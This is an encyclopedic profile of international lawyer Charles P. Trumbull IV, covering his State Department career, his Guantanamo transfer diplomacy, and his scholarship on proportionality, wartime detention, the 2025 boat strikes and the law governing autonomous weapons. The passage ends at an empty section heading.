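# Charles P. Trumbull IV: State Department Lawyer and Scholar of the Law of War

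## Education and career in government and teaching

Charles P. Trumbull IV is an American international lawyer who teaches at the University of South Carolina's law school. He worked at the US State Department for sixteen years before leaving in 2024. In 2019, he was an alternate head of the US delegation at the international talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In his best-known work, a 2020 law-review article written in a personal capacity, he argued that the existing law of armed conflict can govern these weapons. That law, also called international humanitarian law or the law of war, is the set of international rules on how states and armed groups may fight wars.

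### Training

Trumbull graduated from Dartmouth College in 2002 with a degree in philosophy. His first research subject was Cuba, and *Eye On Cuba* (Huang, 2014), a profile for Dartmouth's alumni magazine, traced the interest to a high school exchange trip. As an undergraduate he did research on the island with college grants and published on its economic reforms, and in 2003 he co-wrote a law-review article on foreign investment there. He graduated in 2006 from Vanderbilt University's law school, where he was editor-in-chief of the law review, won a prize for the best student paper and used a university grant to study Islamic law in Cairo.

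He then spent about a year as a law clerk, doing research and drafting for Judge M. Blane Michael of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighboring states. In 2007 he clerked for Philip Kirsch, an appeals judge at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. His articles from around that time dealt with amnesties and victims' role in international trials. Judging by the publications listed in his university CV, he published nothing on the conduct of war itself until he had been a government lawyer for some years.

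### A lawyer at the State Department

Trumbull was an attorney-adviser, a staff lawyer in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser. The head of the office, the Legal Adviser, is the most senior international lawyer in the US government. John Bellinger, who held that post from 2005 to 2009, directed more than 170 lawyers, according to his Federalist Society biography. The office typically assigns attorney-advisers to a region or subject for a year or more, then reassigns them. They tell the department what a treaty or statute allows, negotiate texts with other governments, and argue US positions before courts and international bodies. Because they represent the government, the positions they argue at work are poor evidence of their personal views.

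Trumbull joined the State Department in 2008 and started in employment law, representing the department before the two federal agencies that hear discrimination complaints and civil-service appeals. He also worked on two cases at the International Court of Justice. One was Avena, which Mexico had brought over Mexican nationals whom US states had sentenced to death without telling them of their right to consular help. The other concerned Kosovo's declaration of independence. In 2009 and 2010 he served in Baghdad as deputy legal adviser and legal adviser to the US embassy, where he negotiated a lease worth millions of dollars and took part in talks on a settlement with Iraq. During a short assignment in human rights and refugee law that followed in 2010, he negotiated resolutions at the UN Human Rights Council and represented the United States before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

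In 2011 he moved to political-military affairs, the assignment closest to his later scholarship, which he held until 2013 and again from 2016 to 2019. He advised on the law of armed conflict, negotiated the return of detainees to their home countries, and joined the negotiating teams for two agreements on US forces abroad, one with South Korea and one with Afghanistan. According to Huang's profile, he also reviewed detention centers in Afghanistan for the legal office.

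Much of the legal advice in such a job applies three rules. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty of feasible precautions requires an attacker to do what is practicable to verify targets and limit harm to civilians.

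A commander who wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside an apartment block may lawfully target the depot but not the block. He must estimate how many residents the blast would kill or injure and weigh that harm against the military advantage of destroying the depot. He must also check that the depot still holds ammunition, consider using a smaller bomb or striking at a different time, and call off the strike if he learns that the facts have changed. The legal test is what he could reasonably have known at the time, so a higher death toll than he expected does not by itself make the attack unlawful, and he is not excused for recklessness because few people died.

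States codified these rules for international armed conflicts in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but it regards the core of all three rules as binding customary law. Article 36 of the protocol also requires parties to review the legality of a new weapon before using it. Autonomous weapons make these rules harder to apply because the commander makes his estimates before he knows which particular target the weapon will engage.

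### Guantanamo, 2013 to 2016

In October 2013 Trumbull left the legal office for a diplomatic job as deputy to the State Department's special envoy for Guantanamo closure. The United States had held terrorism suspects at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba, since 2002. In January 2009 President Obama had ordered the prison closed, but it was still open, largely because Congress had barred the government from bringing any detainee to the United States and had set conditions on transfers to other countries.

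Those conditions eased at the end of December 2013, about two months after Trumbull started. When he signed the defense authorization act for 2014, Obama complained in a White House statement (2013) that the earlier restrictions had "hindered negotiations with foreign countries," and he welcomed the new flexibility. The Congressional Record (2014) summarizes the new terms. The Secretary of Defense could transfer a detainee if a review found him no longer a threat or if a US court ordered his release. Otherwise, the Secretary had to determine that steps taken or planned would substantially mitigate the risk that the detainee would return to hostile activity. He also had to find that the transfer was in the national security interest, as Lawfare noted in its account of the act, after weighing factors such as the security situation in the receiving country and the presence of terrorist groups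 there. Congress had to receive 30 days' notice.

The flexible terms carried over into 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wartime Detention Provisions* (2015), and the administration stepped up its transfers. The act for 2016 restored some of the older restrictions in modified form and added new ones, the Congressional Research Service (2016) reported. Trumbull's years in the office fell mostly within the period when transfers were easier, and any assessment of his results has to take that into account.

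A detainee's transfer first required the unanimous approval of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of the men approved by 2015 had been approved through a task force that Obama set up in 2009. Others went before a newer Periodic Review Board, where they could make a statement, call witnesses and have a lawyer.

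Many detainees approved for transfer could not go home, so the envoy's office, where Trumbull worked, had to persuade third countries to take them. Of the 54 detainees with approval in February 2015, 47 were from Yemen, and the administration had sent nobody there since 2010 because of the security situation. Trumbull led delegations from several agencies to negotiate the terms of transfers, which covered security and humane treatment. The usual security measures were monitoring, travel limits, information sharing and help with reintegration. WLRN (2025) reported that the United States typically paid host countries stipends for housing, education, rehabilitation and monitoring, and asked them to keep the men from traveling abroad for at least two years.

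Before a detainee left Guantanamo, the intelligence agencies updated their assessment of him and judged whether the host country could keep its promises. In Defense One's *Obama Administration Transfers 6 Guantanamo Detainees to Oman* (2015), a Pentagon spokesman said that officials negotiated measures to fit the threat each detainee might pose, and that "if we do not receive adequate assurances, the transfer does not occur." The Defense Secretary then signed off, and Congress was notified. US embassies followed up on the men after their transfer.

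Trumbull ran the diplomatic side as acting special envoy from January to July 2015. His predecessor, Cliff Sloan, had resigned in December 2014. Secretary of State John Kerry said that Sloan had agreed to serve only 18 months, though The Express Tribune's *US official charged with emptying Guantanamo resigns* (2014) also carried a report that he was dissatisfied with the progress. When the State Department named Lee Wolosky to the post at the end of June, the Center for Constitutional Rights (2015), which represented detainees, complained that it had been vacant for six months. Wolosky said in an interview held by Duke University that he started on July 5.

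Transfers from Guantánamo were slow during Trumbull's months as acting envoy. Five men left on January 14, and nobody else left until June 12, when a military aircraft took six Yemenis to Oman. The delay was at least partly outside Trumbull's control, because even after an envoy found a host country, the Defense Secretary had to approve the transfer. Ash Carter, who took that post in February, had said at his confirmation hearings that he would not give in to pressure for faster releases, according to the Miami Herald's *U.S. delivers 6 Guantánamo detainees to resettlement in Oman* (2015), and the Oman transfer was the first he approved.

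The six men's records also help explain why the two parties viewed the transfer so differently. Defense One noted that Pentagon assessments from 2008 rated them all "high risk," and that the interagency task force nonetheless cleared them by 2010. The government never charged any of them with a crime. Trumbull thanked Oman for a "significant humanitarian gesture," while Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, spoke of "reckless decisions affecting American security."

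Oman took in 30 detainees for resettlement between 2015 and 2017. One died there, and WLRN reported that the other 29 were eventually sent home, 27 of them to Yemen, even though the United States had spent years negotiating to keep them out of that country.

Trumbull writes in his CV that he oversaw approximately 85 transfers, which is plausible given the public figures. His office moved nine men in December 2013, and 28 more left in 2014, five in January 2015 and six that June, for a total of 48. If he is counting every transfer during his time there, the remaining 37 or so left after Wolosky took over and Trumbull was again the deputy. "Oversaw" is accurate because six agencies, the Defense Secretary and a foreign government took part in each case, and no one official was solely responsible for the total.

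### The House hearing of February 12, 2015

A few weeks into his acting term, Trumbull testified before the oversight subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee, alongside Paul Lewis, the Pentagon's envoy for closing the prison. The public session lasted forty minutes. The committee's transcript, *Update on Detainee Transfers from Guantanamo* (2015), shows that the chairwoman had members hold all their questions for a classified briefing immediately afterwards. So no one questioned Trumbull in public, and the challenges on record come from opening remarks made before he spoke.

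The sharpest criticism came from the chairwoman, Vicky Hartzler, a Republican from Missouri. She said that thirty-three detainees had left in eleven months, and that seven of them were among 48 men whom the administration's reviewers had recommended for continued detention. Five of the seven were senior Taliban figures who went to Qatar in May 2014 in exchange for a captured American soldier, Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. That deal still rankled, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 113-569* faulted the administration over the 30-day notice and said it had burdened Congress's trust. Hartzler also cited press reports in which Uruguay's defense minister described six men resettled there as "totally free." The full committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry of Texas, brought up a man released around 2007 who had just died in Afghanistan and had reportedly been an important helper of the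 Islamic State.

In his statement, Trumbull mostly defended the process. He told the members that "approved for transfer" meant national security officials from six agencies had agreed the man could and should go, given suitable security measures. The Periodic Review Board was also selective. Of the nine cases it had finished, it approved six for transfer and designated three for continued detention. He repeated Sloan's line that the men still waiting were not the worst of the worst but the ones with the worst luck. He also described the prison as "a serious irritant" in relations with allies that hindered cooperation on counterterrorism and human rights.

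This partly answers Hartzler. The review board existed to reconsider men whom the task force had not cleared, which explains how a recommendation for detention could properly change. It does not explain the Taliban exchange, which Trumbull did not mention in open session. He also did not address the reports from Uruguay in that session.

His main evidence was the rate at which former detainees returned to fighting. Intelligence agencies had confirmed that 6.8 percent of those transferred under Obama had re-engaged, and suspected another 1.1 percent. Jackie Speier, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had already said that this group numbered 88 men, so the percentages represent six confirmed cases and one suspected. Of the 532 transferred before 2009, 19 percent were confirmed and 14.3 percent suspected. Better screening probably explains part of this large gap. But the later group had also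 had less time to return to fighting or to be detected doing so, and neither Trumbull nor Lewis adjusted for that in the open session.

Trumbull closed by saying that two goals for 2015 were to transfer every detainee already approved to leave and to speed up the reviews of the others. Four months later, after the flight to Oman, 116 detainees remained, including 51 who were approved to leave.

### The weapons talks in Geneva

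Trumbull returned to the legal office and to political-military affairs in 2016. States were then discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols that ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its parties had held these discussions in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they set up a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts, to continue them. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

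Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, counted 84 countries at the group's April 2018 meeting, along with UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross and academics. She wrote for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, and saw "significant convergence" on the need for new law to retain meaningful human control, the standard of human involvement that many states want a treaty to require. This was a campaigner's assessment, and any one government at the meeting could block an agreement.

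Trumbull served on the US delegation to the convention while in political-military affairs. The United Nations (2019) participant list for the group's 2019 sessions shows him as an alternate head of delegation, under Josh Dorosin of the State Department and alongside Shawn Steene of the Defense Department. The fourteen Americans on the list include lawyers, military planners and policy advisers from both departments. A delegation of that kind presents positions that several offices have agreed on. Trumbull may well have drafted parts of the US statements in those years, but his rank is not evidence that any given statement was his.

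After a year working on Western Hemisphere affairs, including sanctions, foreign aid and presidential permits, Trumbull moved to Geneva. He was deputy legal adviser at the US mission to the United Nations from 2020 to 2022 and legal adviser from 2022 to 2023. An old briefing book of the U.S. Mission in Geneva describes the legal adviser's job as advising on points that come up at conferences and on negotiating and interpreting treaties. Trumbull also worked on Human Rights Council resolutions and served as deputy head of delegation to the weapons convention. The expert group met in Geneva twice in 2022, in March and July, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

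His CV lists service in the legal office through 2024 but describes no post after Geneva. It lists two honors from 2024, the Legal Adviser's Award for Excellence and a medal for exceptional public service from the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

### Teaching, and advice to Ukraine

Trumbull joined the University of South Carolina faculty as an assistant professor in 2024. The university's *Charles Trumbull* page lists courses in public international law, international criminal law, national security law, and the use of force and the law of armed conflict. It lists his research interests as the law and ethics of armed conflict, autonomy in weapon systems, and how the laws of war have adapted to modern conflicts. Between 2011 and 2023, while still in government, he published six law-review articles, including work on detention, civilian harm, and autonomous weapons.

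In 2025 he also advised Ukraine's Ministry of Defense on domestic policies for weapons reviews and autonomous weapons. He did so through the Defense Institute of International Legal Studies, a US military body that trains foreign forces in law. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review new weapons before using them, and it has been fielding new drones rapidly in its war with Russia. The only account of Trumbull's work is one line in his CV, which does not record what he recommended or whether the ministry adopted any of it.

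## Writing on civilian harm, detention and the use of force

Trumbull wrote early articles on amnesties (2007) and victims (2008), and in 2011 he and Julie Martin published an analysis of the judiciary's role in Iraq's elections and the formation of its government. His first article on the use of force, *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* (2012), examined the right, and even duty, of soldiers to defend themselves and their unit against an attack or imminent attack. Militaries around the world include this right in their rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire, but much of the scholarship after September 11 had concerned the self-defense of states.

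### Civilian deaths and the doctrine of double effect

Most of Trumbull's later scholarship returns to the fact that the proportionality rule forbids only excessive civilian harm, and so lets an attacker knowingly kill some civilians. In *Re-Thinking the Principle of Proportionality Outside of Hot Battlefields* (2015), he described the rule as implicitly authorizing those deaths. He also looked at how governments came to regard whole populations as participants in war, and quoted a 1923 speech in which Dwight Davis, then assistant secretary of war, warned that a future war might have no noncombatants. The 2015 article also linked proportionality to the duty to take precautions. In his later account, the states that drafted Additional Protocol I accepted so permissive a rule only because the text also required attackers to take precautions.

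In *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War* (2023), Trumbull asked whether this permission to kill has a moral basis. He wrote it in a personal capacity while legal adviser in Geneva, and published a shorter version, *Collateral Damage and Innocent Bystanders in War* (2023), in Articles of War.

Trumbull starts from self-defense in ordinary life. Everyone has a right not to be killed and loses it only by doing something morally relevant, such as posing an unjust threat to someone else. Philosophers disagree about the details. Suppose someone pushes a large man off a building and he will crush you unless you vaporize him in midair. Michael Otsuka thinks you may not, because the man did nothing to create the danger, while Judith Thomson thinks you may, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Trumbull does not choose between them. He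 needs only their shared view that you may not kill an innocent bystander, even to save your own life.

The law of armed conflict plainly allows soldiers to do this, and lawyers usually justify it with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. Under the doctrine, an act that causes harm may still be permissible if it meets four conditions:

- The act aims at a moral good.
- The person intends only that good.
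- The harm is not the means of achieving the good.
- The good outweighs the harm.

A doctor who sets a broken leg foresees the pain she causes but does not intend it. Under the doctrine of double effect, a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender does wrong, but one who bombs a weapons factory knowing that the workers inside will die may be excused.

Trumbull tests the doctrine of double effect on a case adapted from Thomson. A pilot has orders to bomb a munitions factory and knows that the bombs will kill ten children in a nearby school. If the factory matters enough that ten deaths would not be excessive, and no feasible precaution would spare the children, the attack is lawful. It also seems to satisfy the doctrine, since the pilot wants the factory destroyed and gains nothing from the deaths.

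Suppose two pilots fly the same mission. One dreads the children's deaths, and the other is secretly pleased because he sees the children as future soldiers. Trumbull thinks it would be absurd to call the mission permissible for the first pilot and forbidden for the second. Their intentions may reveal something about their characters, but the children have the same rights in both cases. He also doubts that anyone can know a result is certain and still not intend it. If he drinks a whole bottle of wine knowing it will make him ill, he says, he cannot credibly call the hangover unintentional.

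He then changes the case again, so that two co-pilots know another bomber will carry out the attack if they turn back. They could first drop a small bomb on the school, killing one child and causing the other nine to flee, and then destroy the factory. This uses a child's death as a means, which double effect forbids, yet it seems better than killing all ten. Trumbull says only that the small bomb would be preferable, not that it would be permissible.

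These cases are less decisive than he suggests. A defender of double effect can say that the role of the deaths in the plan is what matters, and the pleased pilot's plan works just as well if the school is empty. The hangover example is also weak, because people often foresee a result without aiming at it, as when a teacher sets a hard exam knowing that someone will fail. Trumbull considers a version of the doctrine that objects to using people as means, and replies that the children have a stronger right not to be killed at all. But the dispute is about whether a foreseen killing always violates that right, and he acknowledges in a footnote that most people would divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one innocent worker. Philosophers still defend the doctrine, including Moschella (2023) in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

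His other objection is stronger, because it works even if double effect is sound. The doctrine weighs harm against a moral good, but the law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which is good only if the war's aims are good. An aggressor's military advantage serves an evil end, yet it still counts in the legal calculation. Even a state with a just cause can kill more civilians through a series of lawful attacks than its cause could justify. Trumbull gives the example of the 1998 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which killed or injured tens of thousands of people over Badme, a border town of no apparent value.

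Trumbull relies on innocence instead of double effect. He argues that civilians who help wage an unjust war can lose some or all of their moral protection, as soldiers can. The Articles of War post compares five munitions workers with five children. Proportionality counts the two groups equally, so a military advantage that would legally justify killing the workers would also justify killing the children. Trumbull thinks that only the workers' deaths could be morally justified, and only if the attacking state is fighting in lawful self-defense.

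He nevertheless opposes making innocence the legal test. Civilians contribute to a war in very different degrees, and few people would say that someone who gives blood for a military hospital deserves to die. Soldiers also cannot find out what each civilian has done, and such judgments can be badly wrong. In a survey experiment that Trumbull cites, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on Taliban leaders that would also kill forty unwitting civilians in a dormitory above them. Respondents were more willing to approve the strike if the civilians were Afghans than if they were Indians or Americans. They were also more likely to assume that the Afghans were collaborating, although the scenario included information to the contrary.

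Trumbull would keep the rule of proportionality but justify it differently. On his account, it is a compromise that protects the broad legal definition of a civilian. The rule of distinction protects every civilian from direct attack, including some who bear heavy responsibility for the war. Armies can accept this because proportionality lets them attack military targets near civilians. If the law banned all foreseeable civilian deaths, he expects states would ignore the ban or start counting anyone who helped the war effort as a combatant. He calls the rule a "release valve" for this pressure. He also wants commanders to do more than take the feasible precautions the law requires, which take military considerations into account, and to make every effort to avoid killing innocent people even when the law would allow it.

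There is little evidence for Trumbull's release-valve argument, which predicts that states are less likely to abandon distinction if proportionality allows them some collateral damage. He points to the bombing of cities in the Second World War, which military theorists had defended on the ground that civilians in industrial societies contribute to war. That history shows that states will abandon distinction under pressure, but not that proportionality prevents this, since they were not responding to a ban on collateral damage. His moral standard is also very demanding. Children live near military targets in almost any city, so a commander who took the standard literally would have to give up many lawful attacks. Trumbull does not say what a state should do if it cannot defend itself without those attacks.

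### Conflicts with armed groups

The 2023 argument covers only wars between states. Trumbull noted that civilians caught between a state and an armed group often have no part in the fighting and no responsibility for the group, which makes their deaths harder to justify. He pursued this point after the war in Gaza had drawn wide attention to civilian deaths. In *Collateral Damage and Individual Rights in Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2025) argued that extending proportionality to conflicts with armed groups was a legal and moral mistake.

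States developed the proportionality rule for wars with one another and historically regulated conflicts with armed groups differently. When states began to fight terrorist groups across borders, lawyers and others worried that no international law would restrain those states. People with quite different motives then pushed to treat the main rules of interstate war, including proportionality, as customary law in every conflict. Most specialists welcomed the change. Trumbull thinks it set back human rights law, particularly the idea that international law should protect individuals.

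Under human rights law, officials may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, so a bystander has her own claim not to be killed, but under proportionality her death is a harm that the attacker weighs against military advantage. Trumbull's position therefore follows naturally from his view that a person must do something to forfeit the right to life. But some states deny that their human rights obligations apply to military operations abroad. If such a state stopped applying proportionality and refused to apply human rights law in its place, civilians would be worse off. Much the same worry led people to extend the proportionality rule.

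### Detention until the end of hostilities

In 2018, while he was a State Department lawyer, Trumbull had already criticized borrowing from the rules of interstate war. *Analogies in Detentions* begins with Adham Mohammed Al Awad, a Yemeni captured as a teenager in an Afghan hospital after he lost a leg in an air strike. In 2009 a federal judge called the case against him "gossamer thin" and said that it seemed "ludicrous" to think he was still a security threat. The judge upheld his detention anyway, because Awad had more likely than not joined a group of Al Qaeda fighters for at least some time. An appeals court agreed and held that the danger he posed was irrelevant. Awad spent nearly fourteen years at Guantanamo before Oman took him in January 2016.

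In 2001, Congress authorized force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but the statute does not mention detention, so the government turned to the Third Geneva Convention, which lets a state hold prisoners of war until hostilities end. The convention covers only wars between states, so the government applied it by analogy to members of Al Qaeda and the Taliban.

Trumbull argues that the analogy upsets the balance between military necessity and humanity. Military necessity permits the measures needed to defeat an enemy unless the law otherwise prohibits them, while humanity forbids suffering that serves no legitimate military purpose. A captor may hold a prisoner of war without reviewing his case because a soldier has a legal duty to return to his army, and the American code of conduct tells captured troops to keep resisting and try to escape. The convention requires the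 release of prisoners who can no longer fight, and incurably wounded prisoners go home before the war ends. Awad, who had lost a leg, would at least have had an argument for early release if he had been a prisoner of war.

A member of an armed group has no legal duty to rejoin it. He may be disillusioned or afraid, or may have matured. Mohammed Kamin, an Afghan detainee, told a review board that he had joined the Taliban expecting the Americans to behave as the Russians had, and that he now wanted his son to have the schools and hospitals he saw on television. The board approved his transfer. Trumbull also complains that the government selectively took from the convention the power to hold people, but left out a prisoner of war's immunity from prosecution for lawful fighting and right to living conditions as good as those of the captor's own troops.

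Trumbull proposed that the United States base detention on the threat a person poses, accept a legal duty to review that threat periodically, and release or resettle anyone who is no longer dangerous. Membership in an enemy group would usually be enough to justify the initial capture. The government already held reviews as a policy, but a later administration can drop a policy more easily than a legal duty. In January 2018, President Trump had ordered that Guantanamo stay open. With only about forty detainees left, Trumbull thought the government could change its legal position without much effect on operations.

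Trumbull's position is moderate. He rejects the view of some human rights groups that the government had no right to hold anyone under the law of armed conflict. His test would even let the government detain some dangerous people whom the 2001 statute does not cover, and would not change who could be attacked.

The weakest part of his argument is its reliance on a soldier's legal duty. A committed volunteer may be more likely to return to the fight than a reluctant conscript, whatever their legal obligations. Trumbull accepts that some detainees will remain dangerous but replies that only a review can identify them. He also cites a newer version of the figures he gave Congress in 2015. By January 2018, 4.6 percent of detainees transferred under Obama had returned to fighting, compared with 16.9 percent of all former detainees. Screening helps explain that gap, so the lower figure is a poor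 guide to the risk from the men still held. It is better evidence that individual reviews work, which supports his call for them.

### The boat strikes

Since leaving government, Trumbull has criticized US policy more directly. In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later in the eastern Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. By mid-December it had carried out 25 strikes, reportedly killing 95 people. In the first strike, US forces fired again 41 minutes later at two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with "narco-terrorists" and that the law of armed conflict therefore permits the attacks.

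Several members of Congress called the second strike a war crime. In *The Administration's Drug Boat Strikes Are Crimes Against Humanity*, Trumbull (2025) disagreed with the label because war crimes can occur only in an armed conflict, and he saw no plausible argument that one existed. He considered the killings murder under US law and probably crimes against humanity. Luis Moreno Ocampo, the first chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had reached the same conclusion in November, and another article in Lawfare took a similar view.

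Trumbull applies the definition in the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The United States is not a party, but lawyers generally accept that the definition reflects customary law. The definition requires an offense such as murder, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack that a state or organization directs against a civilian population as a matter of policy.

Trumbull thinks the killings were murder because the men on the boats were civilians and no evidence showed that they posed an imminent threat. At least one boat had reportedly turned away from the United States before the attack. Drug trafficking is also not an "armed attack" that would entitle a state to use force in self-defense. Trump's statement in October that "we're just going to kill people" who bring drugs into the country was evidence of a policy. The military chose the victims as suspected traffickers,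 so they were not a random group.

Trumbull concedes that the number of deaths is small for a "widespread" attack, so he argues mainly that the attack was "systematic." The strikes followed a pattern, mostly using the same type of drone and missile against the same kind of target. He compares them with the killings of alleged drug dealers and other suspected criminals for which the court charged Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. The comparison helps him because the judges treated those victims as a civilian population and looked for common features in the killings. But Duterte's alleged campaign killed thousands of people over several years, and the judges who issued his arrest warrant needed only reasonable grounds to believe he was responsible, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

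The International Criminal Court could try Americans for crimes on a member state's territory or on a vessel registered there. Venezuela and Colombia were both members, but nobody knew whether any of the boats were registered. Foreign courts could also try US officials, since many states claim jurisdiction over crimes against humanity wherever they occur. Trump would be immune in foreign courts while in office, but not at the International Criminal Court. Trumbull saw no sign that the International Criminal Court planned to investigate.

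### The Maduro memorandum

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, had drafted a memorandum in December concluding that the US president had constitutional authority to order the operation, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026). The department released a heavily redacted copy on January 13. The memorandum treats the operation largely as law enforcement, as Lawfare's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture Attacks on Venezuela* explains. Gaiser reasoned that the president did not need approval from Congress because the use of force "does not rise to the level of war in a constitutional sense." He also reasoned that the president has inherent power to order the arrest of fugitives abroad.

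In *The OLC Maduro Memorandum*, published in Just Security in February 2026, Trumbull and Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, object to one sentence on page 12 of the memorandum. The sentence, which concerns the boat strikes, says that the law permits killing civilians who take a direct part in hostilities "such as by assisting in war-sustaining activities." The memorandum cites no authority for this.

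The phrase "war-sustaining" comes from a long-running dispute about which objects an army may attack. Every state accepts that an army may attack an enemy's military equipment or a factory that makes its weapons. The United States claims that it may also attack some property that finances the enemy's war, such as the Islamic State's oil. Most states reject this claim, as do Schmitt and Trumbull, who argue that even the American view applies only to objects. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which requires a much closer link to the fighting.

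Schmitt was one of the experts the International Committee of the Red Cross consulted on how close the link must be. They disagreed about some cases, including people who make improvised bombs, but generally agreed that a worker in an ammunition factory is not taking a direct part in hostilities. A driver who delivers ammunition to troops firing at the front almost certainly is taking a direct part. Workers in munitions factories far from the fighting are also generally protected under the Defense Department's manual. If an army may not target the people who make its enemy's shells, it is hard to see how it could target someone who only helps raise money.

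Schmitt and Trumbull also point out that US forces dropped leaflets warning the drivers of Islamic State oil tankers before destroying the trucks. They take this as proof that the department regarded the drivers as protected civilians. The warnings fit that reading but do not prove it, and they are weaker evidence than the manual, because the department says it routinely gives civilians more protection than the law requires.

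The sentence also complicates Trumbull's release-valve theory. He had predicted that states would widen the class of people they may attack if the law restricted collateral damage too tightly. Here government lawyers widened it with no new restriction in place. One unsupported sentence in a redacted memorandum may not be a settled position, however. The two men asked the administration to say whether the State and Defense Departments had agreed to it, and to correct it if it was not an official change. They warned that the same reasoning would expose American defense contractors to attack.

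## How he applies existing law to autonomous weapons

Trumbull (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons*, argued that states can regulate these weapons with existing law. At the Geneva talks at the time, a growing number of states and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a preemptive ban or at least new rules, while most major military powers wanted neither. Trumbull doubted that the debate would stop many states from pursuing more autonomy in their weapons. He also noted that a ban would be hard to verify or enforce because private companies were developing much of the technology, which also has civilian uses.

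He therefore focused on how people could use such weapons lawfully. He set aside whether a machine might someday make the legal judgments itself, a question he considered more technical and speculative.

### Degrees of autonomy

Trumbull treats autonomy as a spectrum, or several, because a weapon can be highly autonomous in one function and much less so in another. It might navigate by itself, for example, but leave the choice of target to an operator. He borrows three dimensions from Paul Scharre, a specialist in military autonomy: the relationship between human and machine, the kind of task the machine performs, and the sophistication of its decision-making. He generally avoids "lethal autonomous weapons systems," the term diplomats use in Geneva, partly because it implies that the spectrum has a clear dividing line.

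Trumbull gives the SGR A-1, a South Korean sentry system on the border with North Korea, as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon. Its sensors find and track possible targets, but a person has to decide to use lethal force. A homing munition is also semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target and the munition only searches a confined area for it. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars, counts as autonomous because it can strike without any further human decision. According to *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his article, Trumbull expects "fully autonomous weapons" that would take over more of the decision, including assessing what counts as a military objective.

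Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The Harpy has existed since the early 1990s, so the legal problem is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The same analysis supports Trumbull's doubts about a bright line. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage. An army could make this semi-autonomous weapon autonomous by changing its operating procedures.

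### The commander's decision

The law of armed conflict bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate. Trumbull argues that autonomous weapons need not do either. A missile causes the same wounds whether a pilot or a computer chose its target. Both bans concern a weapon's design more than its effects in a particular attack, and engineers can design an autonomous weapon that complies with both.

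Most of the legal difficulty therefore concerns how people use the weapon. Trumbull holds that legal duties bind humans, who cannot delegate them to a machine. If a weapon makes a choice that a soldier used to make, the law still applies to the person who deployed it. Responsibility shifts from the soldier with a gun toward the people who develop and deploy the weapon.

Lawyers judge these people as they would any commander, by whether a decision was reasonable given the information available. Two commanders can therefore make different choices on the same facts without either breaking the law.

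Autonomy makes this test harder to apply. A weapon may do something after launch that nobody predicted, which weakens the link between the decision to deploy it and the killing. Applying the test also means comparing a commander with others in the same position, few of whom have yet used highly autonomous weapons. Until armies gain more experience, nobody can say with much confidence what a reasonable commander would do.

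Trumbull also identifies a "distributed knowledge problem." The commander relies on programmers, testers, intelligence units, friendly forces, satellite images, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Suppose a tester has recorded that a drone confuses tractors with tanks, and an intelligence officer knows that farmers will be harvesting in the area that week. The commander knows neither fact. If a court treats both facts as reasonably available to him, launching the drone may have been unreasonable. If it does not, he may have acted lawfully, and so may the tester and the officer, since neither knew enough to foresee the result.

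Trumbull presented the article as "the first comprehensive analysis" of how the fundamental principles of the law should apply to these advances in warfare. That claim is hard to accept because Michael Schmitt and Thurnher had already examined autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict in *Out of the Loop* (2013), after the advocacy group Human Rights Watch argued against the weapons in a 2012 report. Schmitt, who later wrote with Trumbull about the Maduro memorandum, also answered the critics alone in February 2013. His *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* distinguished systems that would be unlawful in themselves from those that would be unlawful only in certain uses.

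In 2013, Anderson and Waxman argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work and that the laws of war could regulate them. They expanded the paper with Reisner in 2014 as *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which criticized calls for an outright ban and discussed how existing law could regulate the weapons' use. So Trumbull's main conclusion was at least seven years old when he published it. His more distinctive contribution seems to be his detailed attention to reasonableness, especially the problem of knowledge that no single person has.

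### The accountability gap

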